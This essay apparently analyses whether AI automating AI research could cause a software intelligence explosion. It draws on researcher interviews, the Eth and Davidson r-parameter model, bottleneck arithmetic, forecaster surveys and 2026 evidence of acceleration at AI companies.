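The pessimists expected AI to do little for research, and that already looks wrong for the leading companies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, which is also hard to reconcile with that expectation. The pessimists' reason, that research depends on open-ended problems, has held up better, because agents are still poor at those. P1's limit of 20 to 50% has not been proved wrong either, because it applied only to assistants, and OpenAI's researchers now hand whole tasks to agents.

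The four somewhat optimistic researchers were right that AI would keep improving and be useful for research, but too cautious in expecting it to do few tasks alone. Agents at OpenAI complete most of the monitoring that researchers give them, and almost half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The researchers' outlook would have described 2025 well, but by late 2026 it was out of date at the companies with the best models. It may stay accurate for longer in academic groups that can't spend thousands of dollars a day on agents.

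The two extreme optimists have come closest. They expected researchers to describe an experiment in ordinary language and agents to program and run it, and OpenAI says it has a system that can do well-defined research tasks in roughly this way. On Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement), their prediction is about a 4, meaning AI does most of a task and a person supervises. The agents of late 2026 reach that level on some tasks but fall short on many others, especially longer ones. In P7's version of the prediction, a model manages the code and perhaps the next big training run by August 2029.

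## What do the interviews imply for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion?

The interviews suggest that automating engineering would give AI research a limited but possibly large speed-up. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips, would also require AI to choose good ideas and judge results, which most participants expected people to keep doing. Owen did not ask participants about such an explosion, so this conclusion is an inference from their answers.

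### The argument for an explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, set out the argument in detail. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. AI becomes able to do any research job at a leading AI company that a person could do remotely.
2. The company runs far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones, so its software improves faster. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including model architectures, training methods and data.
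3. Better software makes the AI researchers more capable and cheaper to run, so the same chips supply more research labour.
4. The extra labour produces still better software, and the cycle repeats.

Each cycle also uses up some of the easier improvements, so later improvements take more work. Progress speeds up only if the supply of labour grows faster than the work required. Whether this happens depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Quality doubles when software gets the same result from half the computation.

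Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, AI does all its research, and doubling the quality of its software doubles the research it does per month. The first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 1, the second doubling takes twice as much work as the first, but the company works twice as fast, so it takes 12 months again. If *r* is 2, the second doubling takes only 1.41 (√2) times as much work, so it takes 8.5 months. If *r* is 0.5, it takes four times as much work, so it takes 24 months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

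| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

With an *r* of 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is impossible. Some other limit, such as the time it takes to train a model, would slow progress first. With an *r* of 1.2, it gives only four doublings in the same period, so an explosion could look like fairly ordinary progress for years.

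Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* is probably above 1, because AI software seems to have improved faster than research effort has grown. Both rates are hard to measure, and a fairly small error could change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. The computation needed to run leading image-recognition software halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. If cumulative research effort doubled every 20 months over that period, *r* would be 1.33, but if it doubled every 12 months, *r* would be 0.8. Eth and Davidson use the number of researchers as a rough measure of effort, and efficiency figures like these miss improvements that let AI do something new. Researchers also had more and more chips for their experiments during these years, so some of the progress attributed to their work may have come from the chips.

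### How much could automated engineering add?

The cycle starts only when AI can do all of the research, and most of Owen's participants predicted much less automation than that. If AI removes only a share *p* of the working time on a project, and the rest takes as long as before, the researcher finishes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast.

| Estimate | Share of working time removed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
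| P8, "a few per cent" (taken as 5%) | 5% | 1.05 times |
| P1, for AI assistants | 17 to 33% | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
| P4, for agents that run well-defined experiments | 60% | 2.5 times |
| Hypothetical | 90% | 10 times |
| Hypothetical | 99% | 100 times |

P1 gave a productivity gain of 20 to 50%, so the table's figures for working time removed are calculated from that range. A 20% gain means removing 17% of the working time (1 − 1/1.2), and a 50% gain means removing 33%.

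P4's figure already assumes that the agent works instantly, so making the agent better at engineering adds nothing. This would break the cycle at its third step, because better software would no longer supply the kind of labour that research was short of. The company would speed up once, and progress would then slow again as improvements became harder to find, unless the company hired more people or bought more chips.

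That limit applies only while AI does the same set of tasks. Raising the share of tasks it does from 60% to 70% increases the speed-up from 2.5x to 3.3x, while raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the speed-up from 10x to 20x. If AI takes over research one task at a time, most of the acceleration will come near the end. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence that the eventual speed-up will be modest.

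The formula also ignores time spent waiting for computing power, so it overstates the speedup. Suppose a researcher spends six weeks of a ten-week project working and four waiting for experiments. Removing 60% of the work saves 3.6 weeks, so the project goes only 1.6 times as fast. The researcher could work on another project while waiting, but that project would need computing power too.

On the other hand, a researcher can run several agents at once. If P4 spends two days planning an experiment and agents then run ten versions of it, P4 learns more from the same two days of planning. The formula leaves out this benefit because it keeps the amount of human thinking per result constant.

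The mix of tasks will also change. Once code takes little effort to write, researchers may choose projects that need more of it, and P4's 60% describes the projects P4 chose when code took more effort. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. If those tasks are choosing ideas and interpreting results, faster engineering will help less and less.

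### Could more experiments make up for weaker ideas?

Someone who expects an explosion could reply that AI doesn't need good judgement if it can try enough ideas. The researchers Forethought interviewed said that the main constraint on a small experiment is usually the time needed to code it. If agents wrote the code, a lab could test hundreds of mediocre ideas and keep the few that worked.

But the experiments would still need chips, and most of the same interviewees saw running them as the main constraint. One said researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. Computing power also came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues. Small experiments would also miss methods that work only on large models.

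Eth and Davidson agree that a fixed supply of chips would slow progress, but they don't think it would necessarily prevent an explosion. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a lab could keep doing more of them with the same chips. But much of that saving disappears if each generation of models requires bigger experiments.

Scarce chips also make judgement more valuable, because a lab that can't run every experiment has to choose the right ones and stop the bad ones early. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much better than people AI could be at this. One said that many researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case finding more of them would help a lot. An agent that only writes and runs code wouldn't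 make these choices. So the reply about experiments that need little compute weakens the case that automating only engineering would bring limited gains, but probably doesn't refute it.

### What other researchers expected

Owen asked what AI might automate within five years. In March 2024, Forethought asked its interviewees to imagine that AI had already automated everything, giving an AI company 30 digital copies of each employee. Each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so the company has 900 times as much mental labour. Its computing power keeps growing at the usual rate, and it has enough extra chips to run the copies.

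Forethought's interviewees guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. The low end is below the 2.5 times that P4 expected from automating only part of the work. The two figures measure different things, since P4 estimated working time on their own projects and left out the wait for chips, but the comparison is still a good reason not to apply P4's figure to the whole field. Forethought thought its interviewees were most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress, so the estimate of 2 probably doesn't come from a determined sceptic.

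Field and colleagues asked about intelligence explosions directly. Only two of their 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought automation would take a conceptual breakthrough.

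The company researchers had seen newer models and had watched earlier objections fail. They also worked for organisations that benefit from high expectations, and some participants said that believers are more likely to join such organisations. Academics had the opposite incentive. One PhD student thought that talking about an intelligence explosion could make a researcher look like a crackpot. It is hard to know how much to discount either group's views. The company researchers' confidence about coding has held up well since the interviews, but that doesn't show whether automating coding is enough to cause a software intelligence explosion.

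The two groups agreed more about which parts of research are hard to automate. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the real problem was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of ideas. One company researcher thought the distinction mattered less, and that a model excellent at coding would need only a little more work to be very good at AI research.

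In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. Participants estimated the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. The median probability of this threefold acceleration was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

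The participants then considered how their forecasts would change if AI outperformed people on particular tests. For month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, with nearly all of the change coming from the superforecasters. Outperforming people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it. One participant cited Owen's interviews as evidence that RE-Bench leaves out novelty and open-ended planning, which seemed important for a large acceleration. This is probably the right way to use the interviews in a forecast, since they give a reason to treat success at engineering and success at open-ended research as different kinds of evidence.

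### Has AI progress already sped up?

The strongest evidence of faster overall progress comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's best estimate for well-specified tasks is twice the earlier rate, but 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

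The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, suggests a less dramatic explanation. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ordinary version of the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and coding agents were then too weak to explain that. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. If this explanation is right, the acceleration is a one-off gain, with no reason to expect it to compound. METR also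 thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the early part of Anthropic's acceleration, so the explanation may be at least partly right.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to help researchers if it had doubled the pace of AI progress. That progress comes from both software and computing power. If only software sped up, it would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software research needs labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because improvements get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold benefit.

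In the bottleneck formula, AI must remove 90% of a researcher's working time to make them ten times as productive. That is far more than P4 expected from automated engineering, and it seems to require AI to do much of the planning and analysis too. Yet the agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval were poor at inventing and evaluating a new method. Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better at this, or running many agents at once may help more than the formula implies. If neither is true, AI is probably responsible for less of the acceleration than METR guesses. The acceleration is even harder to explain if labour matters less than experiments, as Forethought's interviewees seemed to think. Giving labour a weight of one-third instead of one-half raises Cotra's range from 4 to 9 times to 8 to 27 times.

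Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own research in its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. This is what one would expect from the bottleneck argument, in which the tasks that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain.

Progress could look steady even if AI helps a great deal with each new model, because that help might only make up for improvements getting harder to find. In that case, progress would be slower without AI.

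OpenAI's data on research activity are suggestive but hard to interpret. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. It had risen along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, and more experiments don't necessarily mean proportionally more progress. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than measures like this one.

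### Forecasts in late 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led some forecasters to expect an intelligence explosion very soon. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly thinks that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, which Owen's participants would have expected AI to do first.

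Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's time horizons put the length of task that agents can manage at 33 times what they manage inside OpenAI and 41 times what they manage at Google. A large gap wouldn't by itself prevent an explosion, because agents could still improve quickly from a lower starting level. Naam's more important finding is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could manage on real work grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predict.
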